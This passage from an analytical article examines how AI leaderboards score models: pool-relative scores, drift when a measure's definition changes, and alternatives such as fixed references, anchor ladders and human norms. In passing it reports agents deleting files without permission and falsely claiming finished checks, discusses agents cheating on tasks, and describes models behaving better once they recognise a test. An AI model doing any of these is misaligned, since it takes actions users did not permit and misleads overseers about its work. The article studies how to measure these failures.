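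The weighting can't make up for pairs of models that were never compared, and it can't turn R's conversation votes into programming votes. Scores would be unbiased in Arena's sense only if the Bradley-Terry model held and the questions stayed much the same, and Arena's changelog describes a change in the questions. Keeping the retired models' votes in the calculation is probably still the right choice, because removing them would also remove many of the links between old and new models.

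### Scores against an average model

On June 4, 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps. Arena assigns each session to one model at random, so users do not compare two replies. It records several signals, including whether the user approves the result and whether praise outnumbers complaints.

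The published score was called "net improvement". For one signal, with N models and an average outcome of Y_m for model m, it is in essence

net improvement of m = Y_m − (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_N) / N

The overall score averages a model's results across the signals. It is positive if the model did better than the average model and negative if it did worse. Arena typically gives every model equal weight when calculating the average model's performance, however many sessions each has had. If a company enters its model at several levels of reasoning effort, that model therefore counts several times in the average.

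Suppose the only signal is the share of tasks that users confirm as complete. Three models have rates of 50%, 62% and 65%, and two stronger ones then join them:

| Model | Completion rate | Score in a pool of three | Score in a pool of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −9 | −16 |
| B | 62% | +3 | −4 |
| C | 65% | +6 | −1 |
| D | 75% | | +9 |
| E | 78% | | +12 |
| Average model | | 59% | 66% |

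B and C drop from above average to below average, although both complete as many tasks as before. The scores always add up to zero, so a leaderboard would have some positive and some negative scores whether its five agents were all excellent or all terrible.

Arena's help page explains that a strong new model raises the standard the others are compared against, so a model's score can change even if its behavior hasn't. In Agent Arena, models never compete directly, so B's sessions go exactly as they did before and only the number that Arena subtracts changes. Arena compares this to chess getting harder when a better player enters, which isn't quite right because a chess player may lose to the newcomer.

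Subtracting the average from each model's completion rate helps Arena keep changes in users or their tasks from looking like changes in the models. If users bring harder tasks, or become harder to please because they are used to better agents, every model's rate will fall, and a reader of the plain rates might conclude that the models had got worse. Because Arena assigns models at random, such a change should affect all of them in much the same way, so the subtraction removes most of it. It also removes any real improvement that all the models share. If Arena printed the average model's rate next to the scores, readers could see shared changes as well as differences between models.

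### From June to August

Some early models appear on both the launch leaderboard and a later one. Arena published scores for 18 models in June, and by August 13 Arena (2026) had 49:

| Model | June | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +10.7% | +7.73% | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.1% | +6.89% | −1.2 |
| GPT 5.5 | +7.5% | +6.35% | −1.2 |

All three scores fell, as they would if stronger models had raised the average. But a higher average would have lowered each score by the same amount, and GPT 5.5 (High) lost more than twice as much as the other two, so something else must have contributed. New sessions add new random error, and because Arena gives more weight to recent sessions, each model's own average can also change as its users bring different tasks. A shared fall of about 1.2 points would fit the table, but three models are not enough to establish it.

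If Arena published each model's average outcome on each signal for both dates, readers could see how much of the change came from the model's own results and how much from the pool's average.

### The November index

On November 18, 2026, Arena replaced this leaderboard with the Agent Arena Index, which it says gives clearer scores. Arena's help page, updated the same day, still defines the ranking by net improvement over an average model, with positive scores above average and negative scores below. But the scores on the leaderboards look different. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 69 entries with 1,487 points and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second with 1,380.

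If an average model still sets the zero point, the new numbers depend on the pool as much as the old percentages did, but this is harder to notice. Readers could tell from a minus sign that they were looking at a comparison, while 1,380 looks like an absolute quantity. The leaderboard also doesn't show how many points the average model has.

The 69 entries include some models at several settings. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, has 1,241 points at maximum effort and 1,232 at medium effort. If each setting counts as a model in the average, as the June method implies, adding or dropping settings can change every entry's score even when no new model is added.

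### The Alignment Index

Arena's leaderboard closest to a measure of character is its Alignment Index, which it introduced on October 8, 2026. It covers three kinds of failure in agents' sessions with real users. Arena defines them as follows:

- An unauthorized action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted.
- A false attribution credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts.
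- A deceptive completion is a claim to have finished a task that is not finished.

At the launch, Arena had compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

Each of these failures either happens in a session or doesn't, so Arena could report the share of sessions in which it happens. That share would be an absolute score if the rule for detecting failures were fixed. Arena could instead report how far each model is from the average, as it does in its main agent ranking. The help page defines the failures but gives no formula for the index, and the list of top scorers at launch would fit either method, so it is unclear which one Arena uses.

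The answer matters for an index of honesty and obedience to users, because only a table of rates would show whether all the models had become more or less deceptive together.

The finding that newer generations do better doesn't establish which kind of score Arena uses, because newer models can also outscore older ones on a relative scale if both are in the pool. The examples of deleted files are better evidence of absolute behavior, but without a count they don't show how common such deletions are. Arena does publish plain rates on its safety leaderboard for open-weight agents, which gives the share of runs in which each model complied with 735 fixed dangerous requests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026).

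### When the definition changes

Agent Arena's scores can also drift because Arena changes what it measures. It did so twice in two weeks in the fall of 2026.

The steerability signal originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena pointed out that this gave a model more chances to score if it made frequent mistakes, and no credit for work that needed no correction. Since September 30, the signal has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily than a single one.

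Two invented models show how much this can matter. Each takes 100 turns. The last column is a simplified version of the new score, the share of turns that needed no correction:

| Model | Turns that users corrected | Corrections that worked | Old score | Simplified new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 50% | 96% |

Q goes from well behind P to well ahead, with the same sessions, the same users and the same pool.

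On October 12, Arena changed its score for bash, the command line agents use to run programs. The old score counted how many turns a model needed to recover from an error, so it ignored sessions without errors. The new one counts failures per command. Arena also replaced its simple rules for detecting failures with a judging model, because the rules had sometimes flagged correct tests as errors and missed real errors. Arena reported that many models' scores had shifted. In November, Arena's help page described the new definition in one place and the old one in another.

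The June leaderboard averaged five signals, including how often a model tried to use a tool that did not exist. By November, Arena listed only four signals, and that one was gone. The change would have helped a model that often called nonexistent tools, even if it still called them just as often.

These revisions probably improved the measurements, because a score that ignores error-free work is a bad measure of reliability. But scores from before and after a revision measure different things, so a difference between them does not mean the model changed.

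### Telling the two kinds of drift apart

If the definition and the pool both change between two readings, their effects are hard to separate and can look alike. Arena says that the newest leading models need correction less often, which the old steerability score failed to reward. The new definition should therefore lift recent models relative to older ones, so an older model would fall on steerability, just as it would if stronger models had joined the pool.

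The remedy is to calculate the score in all four combinations of definition and pool. Take model B from the earlier example, with a rate of 62% under the old definition, against an average of 59% in the old pool and 66% in the new one. Suppose that under a new definition its rate is 70%, and the two pools' averages are 62% and 68%:

| | Old pool | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | +3 | −4 |
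| New definition | +8 | +2 |

B's behavior stayed the same while its published score fell from +3 to +2. Adding the new models lowered the score by six or seven points, and the new definition raised it by five or six, with the exact amounts depending on which change the analyst makes first. Because these effects nearly cancelled out, a reader who saw only the published scores would conclude that little had happened.

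Arena could make this calculation because it has the session records. It promised to publish earlier scores recalculated under the new definition for both the steerability and the bash signals. Those scores would fill the lower left cell of the table for each model. To fill the upper right cell, Arena would also have to keep calculating the old score for a while after the change.

The system behind a model's name sometimes changes too. In August 2026, Arena updated the scores of two Cosmos image models to reflect their maker's servers instead of those of another company, fal.ai. If a score changes after such a switch, the cause may be a real difference in what users receive, so a record of these switches is needed before attributing a score change to the comparison pool.

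### A fixed number with a relative color

EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence by the independent developer Samuel Paech, shows both kinds of score. Models play through difficult personal conversations, and a judging model assesses their replies. The leaderboard gives an Elo ranking from pairwise comparisons and rates traits such as warmth, assertiveness and moralizing from 0 to 10. But the color of each rating depends on how it compares with other models' ratings.

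If the models' warmth ratings run from 7.8 to 8.4, the lowest-rated model may appear in a color that suggests coldness, even though the judge gave it 7.8 out of 10. Adding a model rated 4 would make that color much warmer, but the 7.8 would not change, at least if the judge and its instructions stayed the same.

Showing both the color and the number is a good idea. Developers can use the color to find a model that stands out as warm, and the number to check whether all the models are gushing. But most people will notice the colors first, and could easily think the models have very different characters when their ratings are close.

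### An index that moves without new data

Scores can depend on the pool even when every result behind them is absolute. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many benchmarks into one number. The index measures skill, but an index of trait tests could work the same way.

The index rests on a model much like those used for questionnaires. In simplified form, the expected share of correct answers for model m on benchmark b is

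σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The analyst knows only the results and has to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together.

Suppose a model answers 73% of a benchmark's questions correctly. If α is 1 and the benchmark's estimated difficulty is 1, the model's estimated capability is 2. New models then take this benchmark and several others, and their results lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 0.8. The old model's estimated capability falls to 1.8, although nobody has retested it. Epoch warns that a model's index can change even when the data for that model have not.

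Epoch fixes its scale with two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This fixes both the zero and the size of a point, so the whole scale can't slide as the pool grows. Other models can still move relative to those two when the estimated difficulties change. But the old model's 73% remains on record, and anyone who doubts a change in the index can go back to it. A leaderboard built only from votes between models has no such figure.

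## Tests of direct ratings, fixed reference models and absolute scales

Researchers can stop a trait score from depending on the comparison pool by rating each model's responses in isolation or by comparing every model with a fixed reference. Recent tests only partly support the usual argument against rating, which is that judges rank things more reliably than they place them on a scale.

### Ordering and placing the same facts

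Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested both abilities on questions whose answers could be checked against data from the Manifesto Project. The project's trained coders split parties' election manifestos into short statements and sort these by topic. This gives the share of each manifesto that concerns each issue. Attia and Chudziak chose eight parties from Japan and South Korea and ten issues, such as environmental protection, and asked seven language models about them in two ways.

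One question named a single party, and the model had to pick one of four levels of emphasis, from "not a priority" (under 1% of the manifesto) to "core priority" (over 10%). The other question named four parties from the same country and asked which put the most and the least emphasis on the issue. The results leave out one issue whose official category has a misleading name:

| Task | Models' accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
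|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Pick one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Come within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered the parties far better than a constant answer would have, but they were less accurate on exact levels than someone who answered "not a priority" to every question.

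Most of the errors were overestimates. The models called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72% of cases, but it was one in only 34%. Their ratings still reflected the order of the parties, though. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by these ratings, the top party was right in 53% of cases, compared with 60% when they asked the models for the top party directly. With only 36 cases, that difference could easily be chance.

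So comparison did not clearly produce a better order from these models than rating did. It only avoided asking how much emphasis each party gave, which the models overstated for most parties. This is another common shift, this time in the judges, and no comparison between parties could have exposed it.

When the prompt included the correct levels, the models' accuracy rose to 95.6%, so they could use the scale when they had the facts. This also limits how far the study applies to trait scores, because the models were recalling facts about parties, whereas a judge of warmth can read the replies it is rating.

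### Direct ratings of a text

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models from the Llama and Qwen families either compare pairs of texts or rate each text from 1 to 9. The texts were 334 survey answers that vary in fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements that vary in negativity, and 3,499 statements by members of Congress that vary in grandstanding. People had already compared many pairs of these texts, and a Bradley-Terry fit to their choices served as the standard.

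Asking models to rate texts directly worked worse than asking them to compare texts. The ratings clustered around a few values. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models' ratings of the same texts often agreed only moderately.

There is a fairly easy improvement. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and a researcher can average over these. If a model gives 60% to a rating of 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 8, the averaged rating is 6.5. With this change, direct rating put the texts in order at least as well as comparison did. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 72B with five worked examples in its prompt:

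| Texts | Correlation with human order, ratings | Correlation, comparisons | Typical error, ratings | Typical error, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Negativity | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, comparison recovered the distances between texts better in two of the three collections. That may be partly because the human standard also came from a Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons, so both sets of scores had the same statistical form.

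These results weaken the main practical argument for comparative trait scores, at least when the judges are language models. If direct ratings order texts equally well, researchers can get a good ranking without using a score that depends on the pool. However, the averaging requires the model's probabilities, and companies often disclose few or none of them.

A rating of 6.5 doesn't change when someone rates another text, but it means little unless we know which judge produced it. Licht and colleagues' judge models spread the same texts over the scale very differently. If one judge's average warmth rating is 5 and another's is 7 for the same texts, replacing the first with the second would make all the rated models seem to have become warmer.

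Licht and colleagues also tried combining the two methods. They trained DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the others, on 2,000 human comparisons from each collection to give the preferred text a higher score. Its scores correlated with the human order at 0.89 for fear, 0.89 for negativity and 0.73 for grandstanding. Once trained, the model scores one text at a time. Researchers could build such a scorer for warmth from comparisons between today's models and keep it unchanged. Its zero point would be arbitrary but fixed, so if next year's models were all warmer, their average score would rise. The main risk is that a scorer trained on today's replies might inaccurately score a style of warmth absent from those replies.

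### One fixed reference model

Findeis and colleagues kept pairwise comparison but fixed the opponent. They gave 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena to ten recent models and to GPT-4o, and a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided for each of 40 traits which reply showed more of it. They call the resulting score "strength", although it is not a Bradley-Terry strength:

score = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks one reply over the other. Kappa (κ) is agreement corrected for chance. It equals (p − 0.5) / 0.5, where p is the share of the judge's picks that go to the model under test, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 if the model gets every pick.

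Suppose the judge finds a model friendlier than GPT-4o on 300 prompts, less friendly on 100 and no different on the other 100. Relevance is 0.8, p is 0.75 and κ is 0.5, so the score is 0.4. Subtracting the losses from the wins and dividing by 500 gives the same number, so the score is a win rate against GPT-4o, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Some of the results were:

| Model | Longer replies | More bold and italics | More compliments to the user |
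|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

OpenAI's models changed character more from one release to the next than Anthropic's or Google's did. The companies remained far apart on formatting but converged on compliments.

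Adding an eleventh model to this table would not change any existing score, so it could not reverse the order of two models already there. The table would also show a shift shared by all the new models, as long as GPT-4o's replies stayed the same. If every model scored 0.5 for compliments, readers would know that all of them were more complimentary than GPT-4o.

They would still not know how often GPT-4o compliments users. The scores near zero in the last column may mean that most models now compliment users as often as GPT-4o does, or that compliments are rare in every model's replies and the judge usually found no difference. The share of replies that contain a compliment would show which explanation is right.

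The order can also depend on which model serves as the reference. In the earlier example of a cycle, B beats C in 70% of their comparisons, and A beats C in 40%. With C as the reference, B scores 0.4 and A scores −0.2, even though judges who compare A and B directly usually pick A.

### What happens far from the reference

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions directly, using the public version as the reference. The Arena version scored 0.97 for longer replies, 0.96 for bold and italics and 0.95 for enthusiasm.

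These figures show that the difference was extremely consistent, but not how large it was. A model whose replies were always ten words longer could score 1 for length, and so could one whose replies were always ten times as long.

The same limit affects any trait. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there are no ties, a model's lead over the reference determines its score as follows:

| Lead over the reference in Bradley-Terry strength | Score | Expected losses in 500 comparisons |
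|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 134 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.999 | fewer than 1 |

A model that leads the reference model by 6 and one that leads it by 8 would both win nearly all of 500 comparisons against it, and either could easily come out ahead by chance. If a judge compared the two directly, the stronger one would win 88% of the time. A reference model therefore becomes less useful as newer models' scores move away from its own, as tends to happen when the reference is old.

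For rare traits, the effective limit is much lower, because the score can't exceed the relevance. When Findeis and colleagues applied the same formula to human votes from Arena, the judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 pairs. People usually preferred the reply it rated more offensive (κ was 0.74), but the score was only 0.005. Findeis and colleagues chose the formula partly because it keeps rare traits from topping the list, but a rare trait may be the one that matters most to a safety researcher.

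### When the judge or the reference changes

Findeis and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two judges ranked the ten models in a similar order, with a typical correlation of 0.83, but some individual scores changed a lot. GPT-5.1-Chat's score for casual language rose from 0.03 to 0.63. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for politeness fell from 0.47 to −0.22, so the judges disagreed on whether it was more or less polite than GPT-4o.

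Companies also withdraw models. If OpenAI stops offering GPT-4o, researchers can still use its stored replies to the 500 prompts. The Maverick comparison shows that this works. Findeis and colleagues had no access to the Arena version, so they used the replies Arena had published and ran the public version on the same prompts. But they could not get the Arena version's replies to new prompts. If users' questions change, the old prompts become less representative, and researchers cannot replace them without access to the withdrawn model.

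Losing the judge is worse, because each new model needs new judgments and stored replies can't supply them. Researchers can avoid this loss by using a judge with open weights and keeping a copy.

A replacement reference has to be linked to the old one, much as test makers link two editions of an exam, but scores can't be added across the link. Suppose a new model scores 0.4 against the replacement, and the replacement scored 0.4 against the old reference, GPT-4o. If there are no ties, each score means odds of 7 to 3. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the odds can be multiplied, giving about 5.4 to 1. That is a score of 0.69 against GPT-4o, not the 0.8 that addition would give.

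### A ladder of anchor responses

Several fixed references at different levels would remove most of the problem with distance. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a set of references like this for a benchmark in which language models write as someone from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930 would have written, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. The benchmark measures historical plausibility, not character, but the method would suit any quality that judges can compare.

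For each of the 346 hardest questions, Underwood and colleagues collected one or more real answers from historical texts and three to seven wrong or weaker answers. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared every pair of these reference answers in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to give each answer a strength, and kept those strengths fixed. When a new model takes the test, the judge compares its answer with every reference answer for that question, and the results place it on the question's scale.

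The last step converts positions on the ladder into scores, with the average real answer fixed at 90 out of 100. On free-writing tasks, GPT-4o scored 26.0, GPT-4.1 44.0 and GPT-5.6 71.7. Adding GPT-5.6 did not lower GPT-4o's score, and the scores show the progress that later models share.

The average real answer was assigned a score of 90; the fitted curve alone would have put it somewhere between 33 and 65. A score of 71.7 therefore does not mean that 71.7% of the answers fit their period. Readers can still interpret the score by its distance from real historical writing, which they cannot do with an Elo rating.

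A ladder of answers also needs some of intermediate quality. If the judge prefers every real answer to every weaker one, the comparisons can't determine the distance between the two groups, for the same reason that a Bradley-Terry fit fails when one group of models wins every comparison with the rest. In that case, Underwood and colleagues' software uses a mild statistical assumption to set the distance. Separately, they labeled some strong wrong answers as partly acceptable to help calibrate the scores.

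Six people checked the results by choosing between pairs of models' answers to 90 questions. They agreed with the ladder's order 68.9% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had deliberately included many close pairs, so both figures understate agreement on ordinary pairs. A gap of 11 points between two models was enough to predict which people would tend to prefer.

For warmth, a researcher could write seven replies, from curt to gushing, to the user whose dog has died, and do the same for 99 other messages. These replies would serve as anchors. Comparing every pair of anchors for each message in both orders would take 4,200 judgments, which would only have to be made once. Comparing each new model's replies with the anchors would take another 1,400. The two models that both beat a single reference almost every time would be easy to separate if one anchor lay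 between them, because the warmer model would beat that anchor 73% of the time and the other only 27%.

Readers could also interpret a position on this ladder by looking at the nearest anchors and seeing how warm they are. Anchoring vignettes serve a similar purpose in surveys of people. It is less clear that anchors help when a judge rates texts instead of comparing them. Licht and colleagues put example texts for different points on the scale in the prompt, but this did not consistently work better than five examples chosen at random.

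Anchors can also become outdated. Models may come to score above the highest anchor, or developers may train on the anchors. Publishing only a sample of the anchors would reduce the second risk, and Underwood and colleagues do this with their questions. Models' positions also depend on the judge. Underwood and colleagues use a judge from Anthropic, and they say that testing Anthropic's own models would require a different one.

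### Rates of defined behavior

The simplest absolute score is how often a model shows a defined behavior when every model is put through the same scenarios. Suppose researchers test AI agents for cheating on their tasks, and model A cheats in 4% of runs, model B in 8% and model C in 40%. A ranking would show that B cheats more than A and less than C, but not that the first gap is 4 percentage points and the second is 32. If every model's rate doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but the new rates would show the increase.

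Rates still depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model cheats in 2% of runs in easy scenarios and 40% in hard ones. With 20 easy scenarios and 5 hard ones, its overall rate is 9.6%. With 15 easy and 10 hard, it is 17.2%. Changing the mix can also reverse the ranking of two models, for example if one cheats mostly under time pressure and the other mostly when a task is impossible. Publishing the rate for each scenario would let readers weight the scenarios themselves.

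*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to such aggregate rates for this reason and because they can reflect a model's ability rather than its tendency. A model that never finds the loophole in a task can't exploit it, so a low rate of cheating may reflect weak programming skills. If a later version finds more loopholes and exploits the same share of them, its rate goes up even though it is no more inclined to cheat.

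A more awkward problem is that models may detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when it recognizes a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the measured rate is 2.9%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate is 1.2%. The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but users would see no difference. If all new models got better at recognizing tests, they would all seem to become more honest. A fixed scenario prevents drift caused by changes in the comparison pool, but not drift caused by changes in how often models recognize tests.

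### Scales based on what a task demands

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a scale that accounts for the difficulty of each scenario. They want a model's profile to depend only on evidence about that model.

They start from the idea that both too much and too little of a tendency can cause mistakes. Suppose a model prefers red things to blue ones and has to pick the pot with more money. Even a slight preference for red may lead it to choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but only a strong preference will if the blue pot holds $200. Each question therefore has a band of levels within which a model should succeed. GPT-4.1 assigns the bands by following a written rubric that describes levels from −3 to +3.

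If the band runs from l to u and the model's level is θ, the probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the sides are, and A raises the peak to 1. For a band from −1 to 3 with their standard settings, a model at 1 always succeeds, a model at either edge succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 4 succeeds about 17% of the time. The analyst collects a model's right and wrong answers and finds the level that makes them most probable. Epoch's index works out how hard a benchmark is from other models' results, but here that information comes from the rubric.

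The researchers measured four tendencies in twelve models, with about 250 multiple-choice questions for each. By default, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is close to reckless, while Qwen 3 4B was nearly neutral at 0.11. A score of zero for color naturally means no preference, but for extraversion it means whatever the rubric treats as balanced.

To check the scale, they instructed each model to adopt levels from −3 to +3 and measured it again. For most models and tendencies, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. However, one of the small Qwen models had a correlation of only 0.30 for introversion, and the correlation doesn't show whether the model ignored the instructions or the scale did not detect the change. One estimate for OpenAI's o1 was −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393, because its answers did not determine a level.

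Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics help to predict performance on six ordinary benchmarks. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first from ratings of the abilities each question requires, and then from those ratings plus the bands for three tendencies. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. On benchmarks left out of training, adding the bands raised this score by 0.019 on average, and 10 of the 12 models gained. On new questions from benchmarks in the training set, the average gain was only 0.0015, which could be due to chance. These results are modest evidence that the rubrics capture something real about questions, and weaker evidence for the levels assigned to models.

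The method needs tasks in which a tendency leads to a wrong answer. Risk aversion fits well because a gamble has an expected value. There is no single correct reply to a grieving user, so a researcher would first have to decide when a reply becomes too cold or too gushing.

### Human norms

A score can also be relative to people rather than models. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call a population of models a "very volatile" reference point and propose using the world's population instead. Their scales measure abilities such as reasoning and attention, not traits such as warmth, but the scales' difficulties would apply to traits too.

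On their scales, a task's level depends on the share p of all people who would succeed at it:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task. A new language model can't change these proportions, although better schools could, as the history of IQ norms suggests.

No test has ever been given to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. Each prompt described a question, the people who had answered it and their success rate, and the model predicted the rate for a larger population. To check the method, they had models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members.

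On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions missed by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 for the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, an international school test, they missed by 12 to 16 points. Those predictions correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse overall on that test. Extrapolating from a whole sample to the whole world is an even larger step, and nobody can check the result.

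The calibration also showed that the existing levels, which came from written rubrics, were uneven. The best-fitting base was about 32 for the volume of material in a task, so one step up that scale made success about 32 times rarer. For comprehension the base was about 1, so a step up made almost no difference. Rubric levels that look equally spaced may not be, and trait scales with levels from −3 to +3 could have the same problem.

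A human norm for warmth would be easier to build in one respect, because it wouldn't have to represent all of humanity. Researchers could ask several hundred people to answer the same messages as the models, then report the share of people whose replies a judge finds less warm than each model's. *HEART* already includes human writers on its leaderboard. If every model rose from the 60th to the 95th percentile of people, readers would see the full increase.

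They would also need to know who the people were, because a model warmer than 90% of call-center staff might be only average among hospice nurses. If models became warmer than nearly everyone in the sample, the percentile would stop distinguishing between them, just as scores against GPT-4o stop distinguishing between models when they are close to 1.

### The remedies side by side

With all of these remedies, adding a model to the test leaves every other model's score unchanged. Other changes can still move the scores or reverse their order:

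| Method | What can still cause drift | What can still reverse two models' ranks | Does a common shift show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-against-all comparison | Models joining or leaving; a new judge | A third model; a new judge or mix of prompts | No |
| Direct rating of each response | A new judge or new instructions | A new judge or mix of prompts | Yes, if the judge stays the same |
| One fixed reference model | A new judge; a change in the reference | A different reference, judge or mix of prompts | Yes, until scores approach the limit |
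| Ladder of anchor responses | A new judge; training on the anchors | Different anchors, judge or prompts | Yes, within the range of the anchors |
| Rate of a defined behavior | A new definition; models that notice tests more often | A different definition or mix of scenarios | Yes, if models behave the same in tests as in use |
| Scale based on task demands | A new rubric or annotating model | Different questions or bands | Yes, within the range of the questions |
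| Human norms | A new human sample or judge | A different human sample, judge or mix of prompts | Yes, until models pass nearly everyone |
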